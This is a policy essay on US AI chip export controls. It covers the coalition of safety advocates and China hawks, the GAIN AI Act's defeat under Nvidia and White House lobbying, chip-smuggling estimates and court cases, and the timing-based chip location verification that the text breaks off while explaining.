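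Anthropic has made some choices to its own disadvantage. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. A year later it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported that it left because the council had asked Congress to drop the three chip bills. This put Anthropic publicly at odds with Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Still, Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated principles both favour keeping chips from China, so its support for the bills doesn't show which matters more.

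### The hawks and what they want

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. He now leads the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who also wants to curb the power of large technology companies. The bill's four other original sponsors are two Republicans and two Democrats. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill to keep American chips out of China's military and intelligence services and to give Congress more oversight of chip sales.

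Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act and says that keeping advanced chips from "the Chinese Communists" is a national security issue, not a business one. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supports the bill, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has publicly thanked him for it. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee that compute would probably decide the AI competition with China.

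Pottinger's larger aim is for the United States to try to win its contest with China instead of managing it, as he and the former congressman Mike Gallagher argued in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, wants to rebuild American manufacturing and separate the US economy from China's. American Compass lobbied House leaders for the three bills together with the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026). Nvidia has called critics like Cass "AI doomers", but The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* says he is the opposite.

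Each side has something the other needs. The hawks have votes in Congress and seats on the committees that write these laws. The safety advocates have technical staff and money for research. Both supporters and critics of their network told Politico that Washington badly lacks people who understand AI.

### Where their aims meet and where they part

Safety advocates and China hawks agree on nearly everything in the three bills, but they disagree, or probably would eventually, about the purpose of a US lead in AI.

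| Question | Safety advocates | China hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US sell its best chips to China? | No | No |
| Should exporters verify where chips are? | Yes | Yes |
| Why should the US lead in AI? | To gain time for safety and keep AI from autocrats | To gain military and economic advantage |
| Should US law slow American developers? | Many say yes | Divided |
| Should the US relax chip controls in return for a verified safety agreement? | Divided | Probably not |

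Safety advocates want Congress to regulate American companies as well as Chinese ones. Amodei told senators in February 2026 that if Congress overrides state AI laws, it should put something in their place, according to Senator Thom Tillis in Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). By November, Amodei wanted a federal law with "speed limits" to stop AI systems from improving themselves without enough human control. Some hawks might support such a law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who is tough on China, proposed in 2023 to require a licence for developing advanced AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is also tough on China, but in 2025 he led an attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anyone who thinks the United States must win a race with China can use that as an argument against laws that slow American developers.

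A few groups on the right want both AI safeguards and export controls. Humans First, a conservative-led group that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, published a platform in October 2026 that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Immigration could be another source of conflict. Chhabra told the Senate that the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals.

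The two sides could also fall out over how the US government uses AI. Chhabra urged it to bring the best models of every leading American developer into the military and intelligence agencies. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). People who want American dominance mainly for military reasons may not accept such limits.

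The hardest disagreement would come if China offered a serious agreement on AI safety. To get China to sign the kind of treaty Barnett describes, the United States might have to relax its export controls. Anthropic would keep the controls and negotiate about safety separately. Pottinger would have even less reason to relax them, since an agreement that left China's government secure and supplied with chips would be a way of managing the rivalry. China is not offering such an agreement, so the alliance has not had to make this choice.

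### How the Action Fund argues for the Chip Security Act

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* is a good example of how safety advocates argue for these measures in public. The Action Fund gives the following reasons:

- The Chinese military uses American technology, and the United States should no more sell it dangerous chips than F-35 fighters.
- China has used advanced AI chips to track Uyghurs and other minorities.
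- Smugglers have taken American chips to Russia and Iran.
- The United States leads the AI race because it has more and better chips, and this lead grows into a broader economic advantage.
- Every chip that goes to an adversary is one that an American company cannot buy.
- Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024, and BIS lacks the resources to stop them.
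- Location verification would let American companies export more chips safely, so that other countries buy them instead of Chinese ones.

The list does not include loss of control over AI, any other accident with advanced AI, or the hope that a longer lead would leave time for safety work.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that the Chinese military uses American chips, the Action Fund cites a company that paid $140 million after its products helped with simulations of hypersonic missiles. That company, Cadence, had sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university, so the case involved no smuggled AI chips. Most of the American chips found in Russian weapons are ordinary electronics, which the Chip Security Act would not cover. The smuggling estimate matches the central figure in Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper, but they gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred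 thousand. The evidence that smuggling is a real problem is stronger, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS has called smuggling "just a fact".

The economic argument is furthest from the safety movement's usual concerns. The Action Fund presents it as an advantage that the United States can use its compute to deploy AI across its economy and strengthen its national power. But Hendrycks had warned in "Superintelligence Strategy" that a bid for dominance could provoke sabotage.

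### Is it wise to argue in the language of national security?

One defence of this approach is that the advocates mean what they say. Amodei ranks the danger from authoritarian governments above accidents and misuse, so Anthropic's national security argument is not a pretext. Someone who fears losing control of AI can also sincerely worry about the Chinese military having the chips.

Another defence of working with China hawks is that it works. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed versions of all three bills with support from both parties, and in July 2026 their sponsors got them into the Senate's package of changes to the yearly defence bill. Over the same years Congress passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. Amodei wrote in June that export controls and transparency laws were "not enough", but had seemed to be all that was possible. The safety advocates' contribution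 is hard to judge, because hawks would have wanted these bills without them. An article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) called the bills' inclusion in the package "a big win for China hawks".

Critics object that "national security" can hide the real reasons for a policy. Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, calls it a vague phrase that conceals an effort to protect American economic dominance. The safety groups are mostly open about their general beliefs, and a senator who hears from the Center for AI Safety can guess its concerns. But silence about those beliefs still matters when lawmakers choose between versions of a policy. Those who want only to stop smuggling may not care whether a location system could later help verify a treaty, while for Barnett that is one of the main attractions. Lawmakers can't weigh that benefit,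 or object to it, if nobody mentions it.

The most practical objection is that advocates' own arguments may later be used against them. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States. By July 2026 Amodei was writing that safety testing would have to be global and that the party would need to be "on board". Both claims could be true, since rivals sometimes cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. But a senator who believed Chhabra has good reason to doubt that China would keep to an agreement. If ARI asks Congress for a law that slows American companies, its opponents can quote Carson on the importance of staying ahead. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* expresses doubt that the company would change its mind, and compares its confidence about China to religious dogma. The larger worry is that hawkish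 language makes the race more dangerous.

The government may also use its powers against the advocates themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an export control directive against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of security concerns. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that it lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) accused the company of begging for government intervention. Anthropic's models are unusually good at hacking, so the government might well have acted even if the company had never lobbied for chip controls. Still, a company that describes AI as a matter of national security will find it hard to object in principle when officials treat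 its products that way.

### Money and staff

Critics trace much of this network to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and often treats advanced AI as a threat to human survival. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in the spring of 2023, and the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. It also made several grants to CNAS. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

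People also moved between these organisations and government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports. Buchanan helped design the chip controls. Matheny went on to run RAND, where he told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with Open Philanthropy's money, pays for technology fellows in Congress, government agencies and think tanks. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One worked for Banks before Banks introduced the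 GAIN AI Act. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight calls it a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies their funders have a stake in. Cruz made a similar complaint to federal agencies in 2024. David Skaggs, who used to chair the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know where such fellows come from.

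The organisations reject the charge. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. RAND and CSET say donors do not influence their conclusions, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that it or its grantees had financial motives. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his Anthropic investment, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. This denial is only partly convincing, because in a 2022 document Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that they did not have to share any particular worldview.

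The money helps explain how a small movement gained so much influence over chip policy, but it does not show that donors dictated the policy. The evidence about Banks is thin, since a senator with his views needed no fellow to persuade him. Critics have a stronger case for fuller disclosure, including of more recent funding. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and chip export controls. Brad Carson helps lead the group while also running ARI, so when ARI and Anthropic endorse the same chip bill, Congress should not treat them as fully independent of each other.

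## How did Nvidia and its allies defeat the GAIN AI Act?

In 2025 safety advocates and China hawks campaigned together for the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in October as part of its version of the annual defence bill (NDAA). Two months later congressional negotiators left it out of the final version, after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

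### What the bill required

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed the bill as an amendment to the NDAA on 2 September 2025 (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). On 6 November, they and four other senators introduced a narrower version as a separate bill (U.S. Senate, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

| | September amendment | November Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Any chip above the bill's thresholds | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
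| Exports that need a licence | Those to most countries outside three lists of friendly states | Those to companies based in, or with a parent company in, a country of concern |
| Sales for which Americans come first | Those to countries under a full US arms embargo, or hosting such a country's military or intelligence facilities | Those to companies from countries on BIS's arms-embargo and terrorism lists, Hong Kong or Macau |
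| What the seller must publish | Price, quantity and other terms | An offer to sell, without price, customer or contract terms |

Both versions covered the H20. Its TPP was just under the bill's limit of 2,400, but the bill also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, and the H20 has nearly three times that.

Some early coverage made the bill sound harsher than it was. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that it would put American buyers ahead of allies and forbid all exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The September text said that the government should refuse licences for such chips, but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. The bill gave Americans priority through a certificate that sales to allies did not need.

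Under the November bill, a company that wanted to sell to China had to certify four things:

- It had given Americans a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to buy the chips before the Chinese customer could.
- It had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that used a similar production process or supply.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the export would create such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American customers, within 12 months.
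- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Suppose that a cloud company in Shenzhen ordered 10,000 H20s. The order would have gone through these steps:

1. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are for sale and waits at least 15 business days.
2. An American startup asks for 3,000 and signs a contract within the next 15 business days, so Nvidia must sell them to the startup. A university asks for 500 but never follows up, so those can still go to China, on conditions that BIS would set. That leaves 7,000 for the Chinese buyer.
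3. Nvidia checks its other orders. If an American company is waiting for overdue Blackwell chips, and Blackwell counts as comparable to the H20, Nvidia cannot sign the certificate. BIS must then refuse a licence for all 7,000.
4. If there is no backlog and Nvidia can make the other promises, it signs the certificate and applies. BIS may still say no.

The backlog test could have mattered far more than the right of first refusal. Few Americans were likely to want a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, but a single overdue order for a better chip might have blocked the whole sale. The test's strength depended largely on the word "comparable" and on the bill's definition of a backlog as an order that a company could not fill within "commercially standard" lead times. If a year's wait was standard for Blackwell, an order placed eleven months earlier would not have counted. BIS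 would have written the guidance on these terms, so an administration that wanted to sell chips to China could have interpreted them to allow more sales.

### The campaign of 2025

The bill was a response to the Trump administration's decision that summer to allow H20 sales again, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, included it in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, the NDAA. Representative John Moolenaar proposed a matching amendment in the House, but the House version never contained it.

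On 9 September Brad Carson of ARI and Oren Cass of American Compass urged the Senate's leaders in a letter to keep the provision, which they called "an America First pro-innovation, market-based approach" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They argued that startups and universities were waiting behind larger customers while Nvidia prepared to sell more chips to China, and that compute was the "jet fuel" of American innovation. They mentioned national security but not catastrophic risk from AI.

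David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, asked Republican senators later that month to drop the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought the measure would undermine its plan to sell American chips around the world and conflict with recent chip deals with China. The senators kept it, and on 9 October the Senate passed its defence bill by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. Because the vote was on the whole defence bill, it does not show how many senators would have supported the chip provision alone.

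The sponsors then broadened their support. Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a House bill on 31 October. The Senate bill followed a week later, with sponsors including Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Both bills added an exemption letting trusted American companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without the usual licence. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. Large cloud companies stood to gain from this exemption and from a better place in the queue for chips. Microsoft and Amazon supported the legislation.

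On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were lobbying members of Congress against the GAIN AI Act. By early December the Act had "lost steam", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December. The same day, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that negotiators had left the provision out, and the final bill did not include it. On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

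### Were chips scarce?

The public case for the bill depended on Nvidia being unable to make enough chips for everyone who wanted them. Gregory Allen, who studies AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips had far exceeded what TSMC could supply since 2022. Any chip that Nvidia sold to China would therefore have come at the expense of a buyer elsewhere, usually in the United States. ARI and American Compass pointed out that by late 2024 customers had booked about a year's supply of Blackwell chips. They also quoted Huang, who had told investors in August 2025, "Everything's sold out."

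Nvidia later said that selling chips was different from renting them out. It suggested that cloud companies had rented out all of their H100s and H200s, but that Nvidia could still supply new ones. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, made the same distinction and added that waiting for months might be normal for customers ordering advanced chips. Nvidia also said that H20 sales had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Nvidia made H20s from the same components and in the same factories as its better chips, so it could make more Blackwells for Americans instead.

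ARI and American Compass had a good answer to the claim that there was no chip shortage. They wrote that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order and then export as many as it liked, so the bill would do it little harm. This addresses the fear that the bill would close the Chinese market, but not the complaint about paperwork and delays, which chipmakers would have faced even with chips to spare.

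The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favours tighter controls, studied the question for the H200 in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) and found support for both sides. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers preferred Blackwell. Yet the typical price of renting an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. Triolo was therefore right that a shortage of rented chips need not mean a shortage of new ones. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting existing stock would leave Americans short of chips, though it noted that some Americans might buy H200s at the price offered to China.

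Making new H200s for China was another matter. The H200 and the Blackwell B200 use the same kind of memory, which comes in small stacks of chips, and all three major suppliers had sold their output through 2026. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Using the chips' TPP, the computing power that Americans would lose for each unit China gained is:

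(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

This calculation assumes that memory is the limiting part and that suppliers cannot make more of it. IFP's other evidence suggests that the trade-off was real. In early March 2026, while waiting for China to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. Goldman (2026) reported that even Nvidia's own research teams were short of chips by April.

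Allen therefore had the better argument about new production, while Nvidia and Triolo had a point about chips that Nvidia had already produced. But the evidence from 2026 is less decisive for the debate of 2025. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power rather than chips, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that power might be the main constraint. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cited both to argue that the bill addressed the wrong problem. Exporting a chip is less of a loss to the United States if American companies lack the space or power to use it. But Jassy also expected that chips might become the constraint later, and in January 2026 Microsoft said that demand for the chips in its cloud service exceeded supply.

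### Would the bill have hurt American chipmakers?

Brookings also argued that a right of first refusal would lower the price of American chips. A Chinese buyer would know it could spend months negotiating a deal and then lose it to an American buyer, so it would offer less or go elsewhere. Foreign chipmakers would learn about upcoming sales from the public notices and could approach the same customers. The Senate's November bill partly met this objection by letting sellers keep prices, customers and delivery dates private. The House companion bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), had no such protection.

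Brookings made a stronger argument about the 12-month forecast. A chipmaker might honestly expect no backlog and then face one because a supplier had trouble, and officials could say afterwards that it should have known. The bill included penalties for misrepresentation, so a cautious company might have stopped applying. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft donate to it, but both companies supported the bill it criticised.

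Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, called the bill protectionist in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He objected that it would ration chips that "pose no threat" to national security, such as the H20, only to favour American customers. He also thought licensing delays would send buyers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and that lower foreign sales would leave American companies less to spend on research. The charge of protectionism is fair, given that supporters called the bill "America First". His claim about security is weaker, because the H20 runs models well.

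In a shortage, the immediate cost to Nvidia would have been small, since it could sell Americans the chips it had not sold to China. Nvidia's strongest argument was about the longer term. China could have brought it as much as $50 billion in sales over the following year, according to The New York Times. Huang estimated that the earlier ban on the H20 might cost up to $15 billion in revenue. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers instead. Those suppliers can use the money to improve their products and, once they have a secure market at home, to compete with Nvidia abroad. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that Huawei was already expanding into data centres in other countries.

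Software makes this more serious because developers write their programs for a particular company's chips, and switching to another's is slow and expensive. By Huang's count, Chinese developers include about half of the world's AI researchers. If they keep working on Nvidia chips, the models they release will suit American hardware wherever people use them. If they move to Huawei, their models could help Huawei win customers across Asia, Africa and Latin America. This is what Sacks meant when he warned of developing countries running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's machines. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits* that controls gave Chinese companies "an imperative" to build their own chips.

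Allen answered this argument before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, the day before the bill's defeat became public. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels without any American export controls on the equipment for making them. Tesla's Shanghai factory bought more than 95% of its parts locally, and its suppliers went on to serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. Allen accepted that American restrictions had strengthened China's wish to make its own chips, especially after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, but he denied that selling China more chips would persuade it to give up that goal. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* similarly found that the administration's hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

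China's long delay in letting in the H200 supports Allen's view, since American permission to sell the chip was not enough to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia could reply that earlier controls had led China to distrust American suppliers. If so, defeating the GAIN AI Act could do little to undo the harm.

### How Nvidia fought the bill

For years Nvidia left most of its work in Washington to trade associations. It spent $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* found that spending then rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025. The sharpest increase came as the bill reached the Senate. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that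 Nvidia spent $1.9 million in the third quarter, three times as much as in the second.

These sums alone do not explain the result. Anthropic, which also lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, spent $3.1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Microsoft spent $10.1 million, twice as much as Nvidia, though its lobbyists covered many other issues. Nvidia also had Huang's direct access to the president, which lobbying reports do not measure. Transformer attributes the administration's original change of mind on the H20 to his lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

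Nvidia also attacked the bill's supporters. In early September it told reporters that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had been based on "doomer science fiction" and that nobody should revive it. It accused unnamed pundits of feeding "fake news" about chip supply to Congress. "Doomer" is a Silicon Valley insult for people who think AI might destroy humanity. The New York Times reported that month that Nvidia was using the label to present a Republican proposal as the product of left-wing paranoia, which shocked the proposal's Republican supporters. Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that he did not know "how anybody could be against this".

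The label was partly accurate, since some of the bill's most active supporters did fear catastrophe from AI. But it was irrelevant to whether American companies were waiting for chips, and Banks and Cass wanted the bill for other reasons. The advocates had still made themselves easier to attack by arguing mainly about supply, because they would have had no public case if the shortage had ended.

Nvidia had used similar tactics against Anthropic that spring. In a post supporting the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic "baby bumps" and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said large, heavy and sensitive electronics were not smuggled that way. It also accused Anthropic of trying to use regulators to win the competition in AI. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interests,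 and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented. Nvidia was right that such stories do little to explain how large quantities of chips reach China, but ridiculing them did not address the evidence of large-scale smuggling, including reports that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China within three months in 2025.

Some people may have kept quiet because they were afraid of Nvidia. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, collected accounts from think tank researchers and other policy experts who feared retaliation if they published work against the company's interests. They had heard rumours that Nvidia had tried to get people fired and encouraged hostile press coverage. Adler found no proof of wrongdoing and said the fear might or might not be justified. He also heard that large AI companies disagreed with Nvidia's position but would not say so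 because they needed its chips. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line".

Rumours are weak evidence of what Nvidia did, and MacKenzie was campaigning against the company. But the pattern of who spoke out fits Adler's account. When Transformer published its article in autumn 2025, none of the leading AI developers had issued a formal public statement on the bill. Microsoft and Amazon, which did support it, design their own AI chips, and Anthropic relies partly on chips from Amazon and Google. However, companies also avoid political fights for ordinary reasons, and Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain a lot from the bill.

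### Why the bill fell

Negotiators wrote the final defence bill in private, and most of what is known about their talks comes from anonymous sources. No member of Congress had to vote on removing the GAIN AI Act. The House had never passed the act, which left its fate to the negotiators, but this alone does not seem to explain its removal. The negotiators were evidently willing to consider measures against China that only the Senate had approved. The House version also lacked the FIGHT China Act, a proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, yet Nextgov/FCW's sources expected that proposal to survive.

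Opposition from the White House probably mattered more. Sacks had argued against the bill since September, and in late November officials were still asking members of Congress to reject it. The administration was also deciding whether to allow H200 sales to China. The bill's restrictions clearly covered that chip, so passing the bill would have complicated the decision that Trump announced days later. Huang's visit on 3 December is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the bill was already in trouble by then.

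Nvidia's influence on the White House is harder to judge. Trump listened to Huang, and the administration's arguments closely matched Huang's. But Sacks seems to have believed in selling American technology as widely as possible, and Trump had his own reasons to avoid a new dispute with China. The evidence shows that Nvidia and the White House worked for the same result, but not that the White House would have accepted the bill if Nvidia had stayed out.

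Part of the bill survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires sellers to certify that their exports will not leave American customers short of chips. IFP traces this condition to efforts in Congress, including the GAIN AI Act. But the rule does not give American buyers a right of first refusal, and BIS did not explain how it would check whether a sale to China left Americans with fewer chips.

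## How can anyone tell where an exported chip is?

A licence controls who may buy an AI chip, but it reveals little about where the chip ends up. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. By the time anyone investigates, the company may no longer exist. The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips after the sale, and safety advocates mostly propose doing this by sending a chip a message and timing its reply.

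### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. The figure of 140,000 for 2024 that the Action Fund quotes is the middle of a range in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist produced the estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the unknowns. They modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and forward part of each order to China. Grunewald and Fist took the number of such companies and the size of their orders from press reports where they could, and guessed where they couldn't.

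As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though they called these data patchy and probably unreliable. If their median is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024. The range for that share is 1% to 40%, so smuggling might have been a minor or a major source of supply.

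*Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled. The first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had come to light. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the quantity each might sell. The first method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gave about 700,000.

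This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and borrowed much of its dealer model from Grunewald and Fist. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, Bloomberg reported that the Singapore company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI allowed that possibly none did.

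Even so, the evidence is far stronger than Jensen Huang suggested in 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". One man has since admitted in court to taking part in a very large scheme to divert chips.

### The Super Micro case and others

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The indictment, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers on the defendants' instructions in 2024 and 2025. Allegedly, the company claimed to be the final user, but a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked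 boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer that August. According to prosecutors, the defendants had prepared thousands of non-working dummy servers to show to inspectors. Some of the same dummies were there when the Commerce Department inspected. Security cameras had allegedly filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies.

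AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that this second inspection took place in December 2025 and Sun pleaded guilty to four charges in October 2026. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Texas A&M University, describes two smaller cases. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that had allegedly taken the same route. In both cases, investigators had to work out what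 had happened from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had left.

### How timing a reply can locate a chip

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to tracking chips. GPS signals are weak and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. The larger problem is that a GPS receiver reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust whoever controls the receiver. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that argued for using timing instead, notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or wifi routers has similar weaknesses and would usually require adding an antenna.

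Timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Suppose that an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and wants to confirm that it is still there. The check would work as follows:

1. A "landmark", a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends back the signature.
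3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and the new random number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. It repeats the test perhaps 20 times and keeps the shortest time, because internet congestion can only slow a message down.

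No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

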